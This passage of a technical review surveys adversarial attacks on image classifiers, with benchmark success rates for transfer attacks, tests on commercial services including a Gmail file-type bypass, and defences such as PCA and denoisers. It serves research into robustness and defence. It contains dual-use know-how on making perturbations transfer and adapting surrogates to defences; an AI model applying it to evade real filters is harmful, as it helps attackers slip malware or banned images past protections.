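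Input variation applies the same idea to the picture. At each step, the attack averages gradients over altered copies, which it may resize, shift, dim, mix with another photograph, or cut into blocks and shuffle. Averaging reduces the influence of patterns that fool the surrogate only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The strongest attack of this kind, OPS, combines many such operations with random perturbations.

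An attack that uses several surrogates changes the input in directions that worsen the predictions of all of them, so it depends less on the quirks of any one network. Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so some methods instead produce variants of a single network, for example by fine-tuning it and sampling different sets of weights along the way.

Other attacks target the features in a network's middle layers, because different networks tend to have more in common there than in their final outputs. The attacker changes the image to move these features as far as possible from their original values. An attack called FIA first estimates which features matter to the classification, by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random parts masked, then suppresses those features. BFA refines this by separating features specific to the surrogate from features that other models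 probably share.

One of the other two groups changes the surrogate itself. DRA does this by fine-tuning the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. The other group trains a second network to produce perturbations directly.

The following table gives success rates from the benchmark in per cent. The middle column is an average over four vision transformers.

| Attack | Vision transformers | Adversarially trained network |
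|---|---|---|
| Basic iterated attack | 12.3 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Momentum with resizing and padding | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| Flat maximum (MEF) | 81.6 | 47.6 |
| Many operations combined (OPS) | 94.8 | 60.9 |
| Important features (FIA) | 24.7 | 41.1 |
| Shared features (BFA) | 73.5 | 44.6 |
| Four convolutional surrogates, averaged | 54.4 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuned surrogate (DRA) | 82.0 | 70.8 |

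At this budget, a difference in architecture gives an ordinary network little protection against the best methods. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because the benchmark also counts images that the target would have misclassified without any attack. Adversarially trained networks make many such mistakes on ImageNet, which probably explains why the weakest attack in the table scores 39.7% and several stronger ones score barely higher. OPS and DRA, however, clearly cause additional errors.

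Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than variance tuning, an older method that corrects each gradient with the average over nearby points. They attribute this to papers that compared their attacks with weak ones. They also note that many researchers test images stored as exact decimal numbers, whereas a real attacker has to save the image in a format such as PNG or JPG, which rounds the pixel values.

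Targeted attacks remain much less reliable than untargeted ones. L2T, the best in the benchmark, learns a combination of image transformations during the attack. It produced the chosen label on 84.3% of images for one vision transformer and 41.5% for another, but on only 0.2% for the adversarially trained network. Averaging four convolutional surrogates, which had helped Liu and colleagues, succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers. OPS produced the chosen label on the adversarially trained network 45.2% of the time, more often than on any of the ordinary networks it had not been computed on. The benchmark includes no explanation for this odd result.

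### What happens at a smaller budget

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares attack budgets of 4/255 and 16/255. The larger budget lets the attacker change every colour value by up to about 6% of its range, which can be visible. The classifier experiments use 500 photographs that every model classified correctly before the attack. The models are ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B, and two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attacker has one surrogate model and cannot query the target.

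The next table shows the average success rates, in per cent, of attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 and tried on the other three ordinary networks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FAP (trained generator) | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| P2FA (features) | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| MEF (flat maximum) | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
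| AWT (adjusts the surrogate) | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA (shared features) | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS (many operations) | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

With the smaller budget, the untargeted attacks all still succeeded at least 94% of the time on the surrogate, but most no longer transferred.

The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the choice of attack. At 16/255, plain PGD computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. One of the four, the ordinary Swin-B, shares the surrogate's architecture and was fooled 95.6% of the time, but the other three still averaged 72.8%. Against ViT-B, for example, PGD succeeded 71.4% of the time when computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B and 3.0% of the time when computed on the ordinary ResNet-50. OPS also improved with a different surrogate, succeeding 95.5% of the time when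 computed on the ordinary ConvNeXt-B.

The paper suggests that these high figures partly reflect damage to the images at 16/255 rather than a weakness the models share. It therefore recommends testing mainly at 4/255, with targeted attacks as a further check, since general damage is unlikely to produce the particular wrong label an attack aims for.

The size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation, because PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and fooled other networks only 6.2% of the time. The location of the changes must matter too. Robust models respond mainly to the regions that show the object, so an attack computed on a robust model concentrates its changes there. If people can still see what an uploaded image shows, the owner of a picture filter may not care whether it got through by exploiting a shared weakness or by degrading the image.

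Attacks rarely transferred between the ordinary and robust ResNet-50s, even though the two models share an architecture. At a perturbation size of 4/255, PGD examples made on the ordinary model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. None of the six specialised attacks exceeded 2.2% from ordinary to robust or 6.4% from robust to ordinary.

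Between robust models with different architectures, PGD succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, and individual pairs ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%. These rates look low partly because robust models resist all attacks, including white-box ones. The paper therefore reports a normalised rate, which is the transfer success rate divided by the success rate of the same attack computed on the target. PGD examples made on the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, and a white-box attack on that ViT-B succeeded 42.0% of the time, so the normalised rate is 0.32. Across all pairs of robust models, the normalised rate ranges from about 0.10 to 0.32. It is only 0.01 for attacks transferred from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one.

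Between robust models, OPS did no better than PGD, though it was designed to transfer, with an average of 5.9%. According to the paper, this is evidence that the models share weaknesses that even a simple attack will find. The paper's test marks each colour value of each pixel as +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the loss gradient there is clearly positive, clearly negative or close to zero, then takes the cosine between the resulting maps for two models. The cosine was near zero when either model was ordinary, and positive for every pair of robust models.

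A normalised rate of 0.32 gives some indication of how similar two defences are, but the raw rate is more useful to an owner deciding whether to deploy a robust model. An attacker with the best robust surrogate still failed on more than 86% of the images. But the protection shrinks quickly as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255, the average success rate between robust models rose to 37.2% for PGD and 48.5% for OPS.

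The pattern was similar in systems that answer questions about pictures. The paper changed only the encoder, which turns the image into input for the language model. Attacks made on an ordinary encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against three robust ones. Attacks made on one robust encoder succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while even white-box attacks on these encoders succeeded only about 13% of the time. The paper's highest transfer rates at 4/255 were between purifiers, which clean an image before classification.

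### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker who suspects the target is robust can download a robust model and use it as the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* tested this on a larger scale. It adversarially trained models of 36 architectures, then chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attack used momentum and averaged gradients over copies of the image ranging from almost black to the original brightness, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked photographs, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

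| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target. Ordinary surrogates did limited harm to robust targets, while robust surrogates removed most of their accuracy. Robust targets attacked with an ordinary surrogate kept 48.1% accuracy (lower left corner), but the robust models in the collection classified only 50% to 72% of images correctly even without an attack. The effect held when a convolutional network attacked a vision transformer and the other way round. When the surrogate and target were both robust convolutional networks, accuracy fell to 9.0%.

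*Defense That Attacks* concludes that adversarial training can make one model safer and other people's models less safe, because every published robust model is also a good surrogate. The experiment supports this only for robust models trained against small changes (2/255) and attacked with much larger ones (16/255). White-box PGD at 5/255 already cut most of these models to 13% accuracy or less, so they had little robustness left to test at 16/255.

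The light training may also explain a disagreement with Djilani and colleagues, who found that a highly robust surrogate did much worse than an ordinary one against an ordinary network. A lightly trained model probably still uses many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on. But the robust Swin-B did very well against ordinary networks at 16/255, so training strength can't be the only factor. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust therefore cannot be sure which kind of surrogate to use.

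### Tests on deployed systems

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent test on a working product, Gmail. Gmail first checks attachments for signs of known malware, then uses a small neural network called Magika to help identify each file's type, so that it can send the file to a scanner for that type. The researchers, who had Gmail's permission, changed a few bytes of a file so that Magika mistook its type and, for example, a malicious PDF went to the scanner for Windows programs. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. As a proof of concept, they also got malware past all of Gmail's checks.

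Nasr and colleagues' attack on Gmail was matched, because Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail used the same ones. They guessed this and confirmed it by sending a few samples and comparing the results. An outsider can therefore sometimes get white-box access to a commercial system without breaking in. The researchers then developed a defence against attackers who lack some of the defender's secrets, and Google deployed it. Even a well-resourced attacker now needs 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The model became both harder to fool and harder to copy, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from secrecy.

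Tests on commercial image services come closer to architecture mismatch, since outsiders know neither the models nor the training data. *StyLess* (2023) used ResNet-50 to attack Google Cloud Vision. An existing attack changed the service's top label for 75.6% of 1,000 images, and the paper's own method changed it for 85.2%. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reached a 91% success rate on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 12/255. It used 20 surrogates and averaged 2.9 queries per image, so it was not a pure transfer attack. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates over 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image.

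These rates are much higher than the laboratory rates for 4/255, partly because of how the researchers counted successes. The services use their own labels, many of which overlap, so a new top label need not be a serious mistake. An attack that changes a photograph's top label from "dog" to "mammal" counts as a success, although the new label is still true. For a filter that blocks or admits pictures, only a change between "block" and "admit" would matter. The services may also have replaced their models since these tests.

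The best targeted result calls for the same caution. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) attacked Google Cloud Vision with examples made on ResNet-50 and succeeded on 342 of 500 images (68%), compared with 232 for an earlier method. An attack counted as successful if the chosen class, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere among the ten labels returned, whereas most laboratory tests require the chosen class to come first.

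Attackers may not need a surrogate. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that simple image transformations fooled the same four companies' services about 100% of the time.

### Whether real attackers use such methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that research has drifted away from what attackers do. From three industry case studies, they conclude that attackers use simple tactics, which is why security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients.

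The argument is especially strong for intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels. Outsiders usually can't query these systems either. The paper considers blind changes, which require no model, the most practical attack.

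Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that very few cases are known in practice, and give the usual explanation that computing an attack is rarely the easiest way to reach the goal. They present Gmail as an exception because misleading Magika took only a standard attack and a few bytes, whereas hiding malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious. Their example counters the claim that such attacks are never worth the trouble, but it came from researchers rather than criminals.

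The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. A filter that wrongly admits a picture raises no alarm, and someone who later finds the picture may not be able to tell whether the attacker computed the change or found it by trial and error. Still, the known frauds suggest that other methods pay well. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes criminals who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and invoiced the government for $77 million.

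Raff and colleagues also work out when a robust model is worth having. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of all inputs are attacks, and a robust model would be less accurate by z. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on the robust one achieve nothing. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

z < A · p

If accuracy is 95% and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Few robust image classifiers come close to a loss that small, and Raff and colleagues add that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

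Their assumption that every attack succeeds is too pessimistic for a mismatched attacker. If only a share s of attacks transfer, the limit becomes A · p · s. With the 14.3% that OPS achieved at 4/255, the robust model may lose only 0.14 points. On the other hand, a mistake that an attacker has arranged may cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs c times as much, the limit is

z < c · A · p · s / (1 − p + c · p)

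If c = 100 and the other values stay the same, the robust model may lose 6.8 points. So the answer depends at least as much on how much damage one successful attack can do as on how often attacks transfer.

Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. They still consider evasion without full knowledge a realistic threat because it requires so little information. In one of their cases, researchers used information that Proofpoint's spam filter left in e-mails to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to craft messages that got through. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because other parts of the detection system were still working.

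Transfer has practical advantages for an attacker. Surrogates are free to download, and the work leaves no trace on the target until the attacker submits the result. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023) explain in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this matters because systems that look for harmful content respond to each input they flag, for example with additional security filters. A query attack that produces many flagged inputs is therefore harder to carry out than the number of queries suggests.

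A low success rate may also be enough if the attacker can try many times. If each picture has a 14.3% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, ten pictures give a 79% chance of at least one success. At 0.4%, the rate for PGD from the ordinary to the robust ResNet-50, that chance is only 4%. Both figures overstate the attacker's chances. The attempts are not independent, since a target that resists one example from a surrogate will probably resist similar ones, and a user whose uploads keep failing may lose the account. The figures also don't apply to an attacker who needs one particular picture to pass, or one particular wrong label.

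Raff and colleagues expect that, as companies close off easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. They advise governments, banks and model suppliers to prepare first, because these organizations face the attackers with the most to gain or the most resources.

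## Removing low-variance directions from the data

Ordinary classifiers are easy to fool partly because they rely on patterns that hardly vary between inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a defence that removes these patterns from every input or discourages the classifier from using them. They attacked the same defended classifier with and without knowledge of the defence, so their results show how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

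### Choosing the transformation

The owner computes the linear transformation B from the training data X, a matrix with one column per example. The owner then trains a new classifier on BX and applies B to every later input.

The main way to choose B is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. To do this, it subtracts the average example from the data and decomposes the matrix

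C = XXᵀ = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are the directions, called principal components. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are proportional to the variances along these components. The owner keeps the first k components and discards the rest, so B turns each input into k numbers. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but 331 components hold 99% of the variance because pixels near the edges are nearly always black and neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

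Anti-whitening is a gentler alternative. Whitening is a common preparatory step that gives all components the same variance, and anti-whitening does the opposite, exaggerating the differences between them:

B = Λ^(c/2) Uᵀ

With c = 2, a component with a hundredth of another's variance shrinks a hundred times as much. The classifier can still use the smaller component, but only by giving it a very large weight.

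Both versions are cheap to run. The owner computes the components once, and projecting a digit onto 80 of them takes about 63,000 multiplications.

Putting PCA in front of a neural network was not a new idea. In *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) argued that a transformation nobody can reverse would stop attackers from tracing the gradient back from the output to the input. That argument fails for PCA because B is linear, so a white-box attacker gets the gradient for the original input by multiplying the classifier's gradient by Bᵀ. Bhagoji and colleagues wanted to move the nearest adversarial example further from the original input, not to make adversarial examples hard to compute.

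### How it changes a linear classifier

A linear transformation that removes low-variance components can be useful even in front of a support vector machine (SVM) or a neural network. Both begin with a linear step of their own and could learn to ignore those components, but ordinary training does not encourage this.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear SVM with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Training finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

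½ wᵀw + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b))

The sum penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The regulariser, ½ wᵀw, penalises large weights.

If the owner trains on Bx instead of x, the SVM learns weights u for the transformed data. The combined classifier then has weights w = Bᵀu on the original input. When B is invertible, substituting u = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w shows that the owner has in effect minimised

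½ wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b))

The sum is the same as before, so B changes only how heavily each weight is penalised. Dividing all inputs by the same number increases every penalty equally, which is ordinary regularisation. Anti-whitening makes the penalty on a weight for component i proportional to 1/λᵢᶜ, so weights on low-variance components are penalised very heavily. PCA with discarded components is not invertible, and in effect puts an infinite penalty on weights for the components it drops.

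Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that training an SVM with regularisation is exactly equivalent to training one with built-in protection against disturbances of the data.

Low-variance components help an attacker because a classifier needs large weights to use them. For two components to influence the output equally, their weights must be inversely proportional to their standard deviations. Bhagoji and colleagues found roughly this pattern in an SVM trained on MNIST, except that the first component had the largest weight because it lies close to the difference between the class averages. The smallest successful attack on a linear classifier moves the input along the weight vector, so it mostly changes the components with large weights and little variance.

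Suppose the data have two equally informative components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A linear classifier that gives them equal influence has weights of 1 and 10. An input at (1, 0.1) gets a score of 2, and a step of 0.2 against the weights lowers the score to 0. If the defender removes the second component, the score becomes 1 and depends only on the first component. A white-box attacker then needs a step of 1, five times the original. An attacker who does not know about the removal still moves mainly along the second component and needs a step of about 10, because only a tenth of each step goes into the first.

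Removing the component therefore moves the boundary further from the input, which protects the classifier regardless of what the attacker knows. It also removes most of the perturbation if the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

Removing these directions reduces the classifier's accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that in a linear model, an l2 perturbation of size ε lowers a component's correlation with the correct class by ε divided by the component's standard deviation. In pictures of trucks and frogs, the fragile components were also less useful individually. But Goh could combine many of them into a single feature that was useful and still fragile, so a classifier that drops them all loses some useful information.

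### The linear SVM on MNIST

Bhagoji and colleagues tested a linear SVM against the optimal attack, which finds the shortest l2 step to any wrong class. With a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99% of digits when there was no defence. When the owner kept only 80 components and the attacker did not know about the defence (classifier mismatch), the success rate fell to 2%. A white-box attacker who computed the attack on the defended classifier succeeded 19.75% of the time.

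Most of the improvement at this budget does not depend on keeping the defence secret. The defence appears to lower the attacker's success rate by 97 percentage points when the attacker doesn't know about it, and by about 79 points when the attacker does.

The attacker's ignorance of the defense matters more as the budget grows. At a budget of 1.0, the mismatched attacker succeeded only 3.4% of the time, while a white-box attacker needed a budget of only 0.95 to make the classifier mislabel half of the test digits. Nearly half of the apparent protection at 1.0 therefore depends on keeping the defense secret.

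The budgets needed for a 60% success rate differ in the same way. With 80 components, the white-box attacker needed 6 times the budget that was enough against the undefended SVM, and the mismatched attacker needed 25 times that budget. The mismatched attacker therefore needed about four times the white-box attacker's budget, which would correspond to a gradient alignment of roughly 0.24.

An attacker could remove this disadvantage by learning very little about the defense. The mismatched attacker can already reproduce the undefended SVM exactly, and PCA always gives the same components for the same data. An attacker who learns that the owner uses PCA with 80 components can therefore rebuild the defended classifier and run a white-box attack on it. Even without knowing the number of components, the attacker could restrict the perturbation to the first 40, which pass unchanged through any version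 that keeps at least 40. The 19.75% figure is a better guide than 2% for an owner who cannot be sure of keeping the method secret.

Cutting the number of components to about 100 greatly reduces the attacker's success, and cutting it further has a much smaller effect. At a budget of 1.0, the mismatched attacker succeeded 56.7% of the time against 331 components, 5.9% against 100, 4.4% against 30 and 1.4% against 10. Keeping 99% of the variance, which takes 331 components, therefore leaves many of the directions the attack uses.

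Using 80 components lowered the SVM's accuracy on unaltered digits from 91.52% to 90.64%, a loss of 0.88 points. The paper's summary table lists the loss as 0.22%, but that matches the detailed figures for a neural network, not the SVM. With 40 components, the SVM's accuracy fell to 89.03%. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the linear SVM, but it hardly helped.

The gain was smaller on the other dataset, phone sensor readings from people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. Each reading has 561 features, and the owner kept 70 components. White-box attack success at a budget of 0.5 fell from 77.3% to 48.3%, and accuracy fell from 96.67% to 94.37%. To succeed 90% of the time, an attacker needed a budget of 0.93 instead of 0.65.

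### Neural networks

To test attacks between different architectures, Bhagoji and colleagues used two fully connected networks. The surrogate, FC100-100-10, has two hidden layers of 100 units and one output for each digit. The target, FC200-200-200-10, has three hidden layers of 200 units. They also ran white-box attacks on the smaller network. The table lists success rates at an l2 budget of 1.5, both without PCA and with PCA keeping 40 components.

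| Setting | Target | Attack | Without PCA | With PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture mismatch | FC200-200-200-10 | Fast gradient | 51.2% | 13.2% |
| White-box | FC100-100-10 | Fast gradient | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| White-box | FC100-100-10 | Carlini-Wagner | About 90% | 63.8% |

The budget needed for a 40% success rate rose from 1.3 to 2.5 under architecture mismatch. For the white-box fast gradient attack, the budget needed for a 60% success rate rose from 1.3 to 2.0.

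PCA cut the mismatched attacker's success to about a quarter and the white-box attacker's to a little over half, which fits the SVM results. But the two settings are not directly comparable because they have different targets, and the larger network may gain more from PCA for reasons unrelated to what the attacker knows.

The 13.2% figure probably also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because Bhagoji and colleagues used only the one-step fast gradient attack here. Against the smaller network with PCA, the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack raised white-box success from 39.2% to 63.8%. Attacks designed to transfer might likewise do better when the architectures differ. The test also used only one surrogate, and both networks were fully connected, so their architectures differed only mildly.

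White-box attacks in the l-infinity norm gave similar results. When the fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by 0.05, PCA lowered its success on the smaller network from 41.6% to 10.1%. At 0.11, PCA lowered it from 91.6% to 48.9%.

Anti-whitening did slightly better than PCA overall. With c = 2, the white-box fast gradient attack succeeded 34.4% of the time at a budget of 1.5, compared with 39.2% for PCA. At a budget of 1.0 the two were about equal. Anti-whitening also lowered accuracy less, from 97.47% to 97.32%, while PCA with 40 components lowered it to 96.71%.

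The defence helped a convolutional network only marginally. This is a serious limitation, because convolutional networks were already the best classifiers for images, including MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues thought PCA probably removes some of the local detail that convolutional layers use, and suggested trying non-linear methods such as autoencoders.

### Carlini and Wagner's white-box tests

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They trained 26 versions of FC100-100-10, keeping between 9 and 784 components, and measured the average l2 change that a targeted attack needed. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring a change nearly three times as large as the version with all 784 did.

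However, this version was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network without a defence. The convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5%, compared with 97% or higher for the PCA versions with more than 25 components. Switching to a convolutional network would therefore have been a better way to make a digit classifier more robust than adding PCA.

Carlini and Wagner then checked whether PCA would help a convolutional network. They projected each digit onto the first principal components, turned the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. With at least 25 components, the network was 99% accurate but no more robust than an ordinary one. They concluded that restricting an attacker to the first principal components is not an effective defence.

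Carlini and Wagner also found a reason to distrust MNIST as a test of methods based on PCA. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed detecting adversarial examples by their unusually large values on low-variance components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this effect on MNIST but traced it to border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits and which attacks often brighten slightly. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. On MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the first components.

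The border pixels cannot explain all of the results from Bhagoji and colleagues. Their version with 331 components had already discarded the last 74, yet more than half of the mismatched attacks at a budget of 1.0 still succeeded. Removing components between the 100th and the 331st, which do vary in real digits, produced the larger improvement.

The two papers largely agree on the measurements. Both found that PCA makes a fully connected network harder to fool, even for an attacker who knows about it, and neither found a worthwhile gain for a convolutional network. They reached different conclusions because Bhagoji and colleagues compared each classifier with its own undefended version, while Carlini and Wagner compared the defence with the best ordinary alternative. Carlini and Wagner tested the defence only against white-box attacks, so their results do not contradict the low attack success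 rates under mismatch. Their results show that PCA adds little lasting protection to convolutional networks, which an owner would probably use for images.

### Larger images

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, tested PCA on 1,000 photographs under both kinds of mismatch. They created all the adversarial images using Inception-v3, a convolutional network. They then submitted the images to the same network with a defence added to test classifier mismatch, and to the related Inception-v4 to test architecture mismatch.

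Under architecture mismatch, PCA did not perform well against any of the three attacks tested. Small perturbations hardly transferred even without a defence, so there was little to protect against. Under classifier mismatch, JPEG compression usually matched or beat PCA, although a version of PCA that works on small patches beat JPEG against large one-step perturbations.

PCA also reduced accuracy much more than it did on MNIST. The accuracy of Inception-v4 on unaltered images fell from 96.7% to 85.3%, or to 81.1% with the patch version. JPEG compression lowered it only to 91.2%.

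Shaham and colleagues tested a slightly different defence. They computed separate components for each image instead of one set for the whole dataset, and they did not retrain the networks on the transformed images. A network not trained on such images is likely to make more mistakes on them, which may account for part of the lost accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding PCA to an already trained network than against the full method from 2017.

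Shaham and colleagues also described a simple attack on such defences. The attacker computes the gradient g on the undefended network and keeps only the part that lies along the components the defence retains. If those components are the columns of D, this part is DDᵀg. An attacker who knows which components the defence retains can therefore adapt an ordinary surrogate without training a new one.

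### Which directions to remove

The defence assumes that attacks depend mainly on the components with the least variance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) supports this only in part. In the deep networks it examines, the highest-variance components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, but the middle ones contribute the most individually. Discarding only the lowest-variance components therefore leaves the attacker some of the most useful ones.

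How many directions to remove may depend on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. In tests on health sensor data, *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that PCA helped only when the number of components was close to this dimension, and warned that even then it did not guarantee robustness.

Image data has a very low intrinsic dimension. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class span about 10 to 20 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while the set of images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class spans about 3,060. Across 18 networks, this set had a lower dimension in the more robust networks, but even in the best it was still about 250 by the same measure.

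Work by Salvatore and colleagues suggests why PCA falls short, though they did not test it. A digit classifier that keeps 80 components gives the same answer however much an input changes along the other 704 directions, so the set of inputs it assigns to a class still extends in at least 704 dimensions. PCA prevents the attacker from using those directions, but it does not make the classifier less confident about inputs that look nothing like a digit.

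Variance may also be the wrong basis for choosing directions. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels, by training a small network on 100 to 200 components. On MNIST, when a white-box fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to random guessing with PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA.

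Their theory gives an exact guarantee when the classifier after the projection is linear. If W is the projection, u the classifier's weights and m the margin by which the correct class leads, no change with an l2 norm below

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂

can alter the answer. For the l-infinity norm, the limit is m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁. Sparse components can make the l-infinity limit larger by concentrating the weights on fewer pixels. The l2 case is less clear, because ordinary PCA already has the smallest possible operator norm (the most that W can stretch an input) for components of unit length. This fits the experiments, where sparse PCA had its largest advantage in the l-infinity norm.

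Sparse PCA also did slightly better against Square Attack, which queries the target model. Steunou and colleagues did not test transferred attacks, so we don't know whether sparse PCA would also widen the gap between informed and uninformed attackers.

Theoretical work on linear classifiers also raises doubt about favouring some directions over others. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed adversarial training that protects some directions more than others. They showed that protecting fragile features helps, and that the owner can protect some directions without losing accuracy. But protecting all directions equally was also effective, and it does not require the owner to predict which directions an attacker will use.

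*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that PCA conflicts with adversarial training, although Bhagoji and colleagues had hoped the two would work together. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, adding PCA to adversarially trained networks significantly lowered their accuracy both on unaltered images and under a 40-step PGD attack. The paper argues that this happens because PCA chooses directions that keep the data close to a flat surface, while adversarial training pushes the data away from the surfaces that separate a network's responses.

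## Cleaning the input with a trained denoiser

PCA removes the same directions from every input, whatever an attacker may have done to it. A denoiser is a neural network trained on examples to remove what attacks add to an image before the image reaches the classifier. The owner can add one without retraining the classifier.

The usual design is a denoising autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the image into fewer numbers, and its second half, the decoder, uses these to rebuild a full-sized image. To train it, the owner attacks the training images, feeds in the attacked copies and adjusts the weights to bring the output as close as possible to the clean originals. For an image x with n pixels, its attacked copy x̃ and an autoencoder D, training lowers the mean squared error

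(1/n) · ‖D(x̃) − x‖₂²

The owner also feeds in clean images, with the same images as the goal, so that the autoencoder learns to leave ordinary inputs alone.

A denoiser of this kind learns to remove the noise in its training images, which comes from attacks on the particular networks the owner chose. An attacker with a different surrogate produces different noise. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) reports a mild form of this problem on MNIST. The attacks fooled an undefended convolutional network every time. An autoencoder trained on attacks against that network cut its error rate to 2.6%, while autoencoders trained on attacks against three other networks cut it only to about 8%.

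They also found that the defence can make a classifier easier to attack. A white-box attacker who computed the gradient through both the autoencoder and the convolutional network needed less than half the average distortion needed against the network alone.

Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, tested a denoiser under both kinds of mismatch. Their target was FC100-100-10, the small network that Bhagoji and colleagues had used. They trained the denoiser on one-step attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 against this architecture, then averaged the target's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.5.

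| Surrogate | No defence | Compression only | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture (classifier mismatch) | 13.8% | 51.1% | 95.6% |
| FC200-200-100-10 (architecture mismatch) | 18.5% | 48.6% | 78.4% |

The attacker with the wrong architecture did slightly worse against the bare classifier but much better against the denoiser, where the error rate was 21.6%, compared with 4.4% for the attacker with the right architecture. Knowing less about the target helped because the denoiser had been trained on noise made with a different network from the one this attacker used. The middle column supports this explanation. It shows an autoencoder that only compresses the image, much as PCA does, and was not trained on adversarial examples. Its results were almost the same for both attackers.

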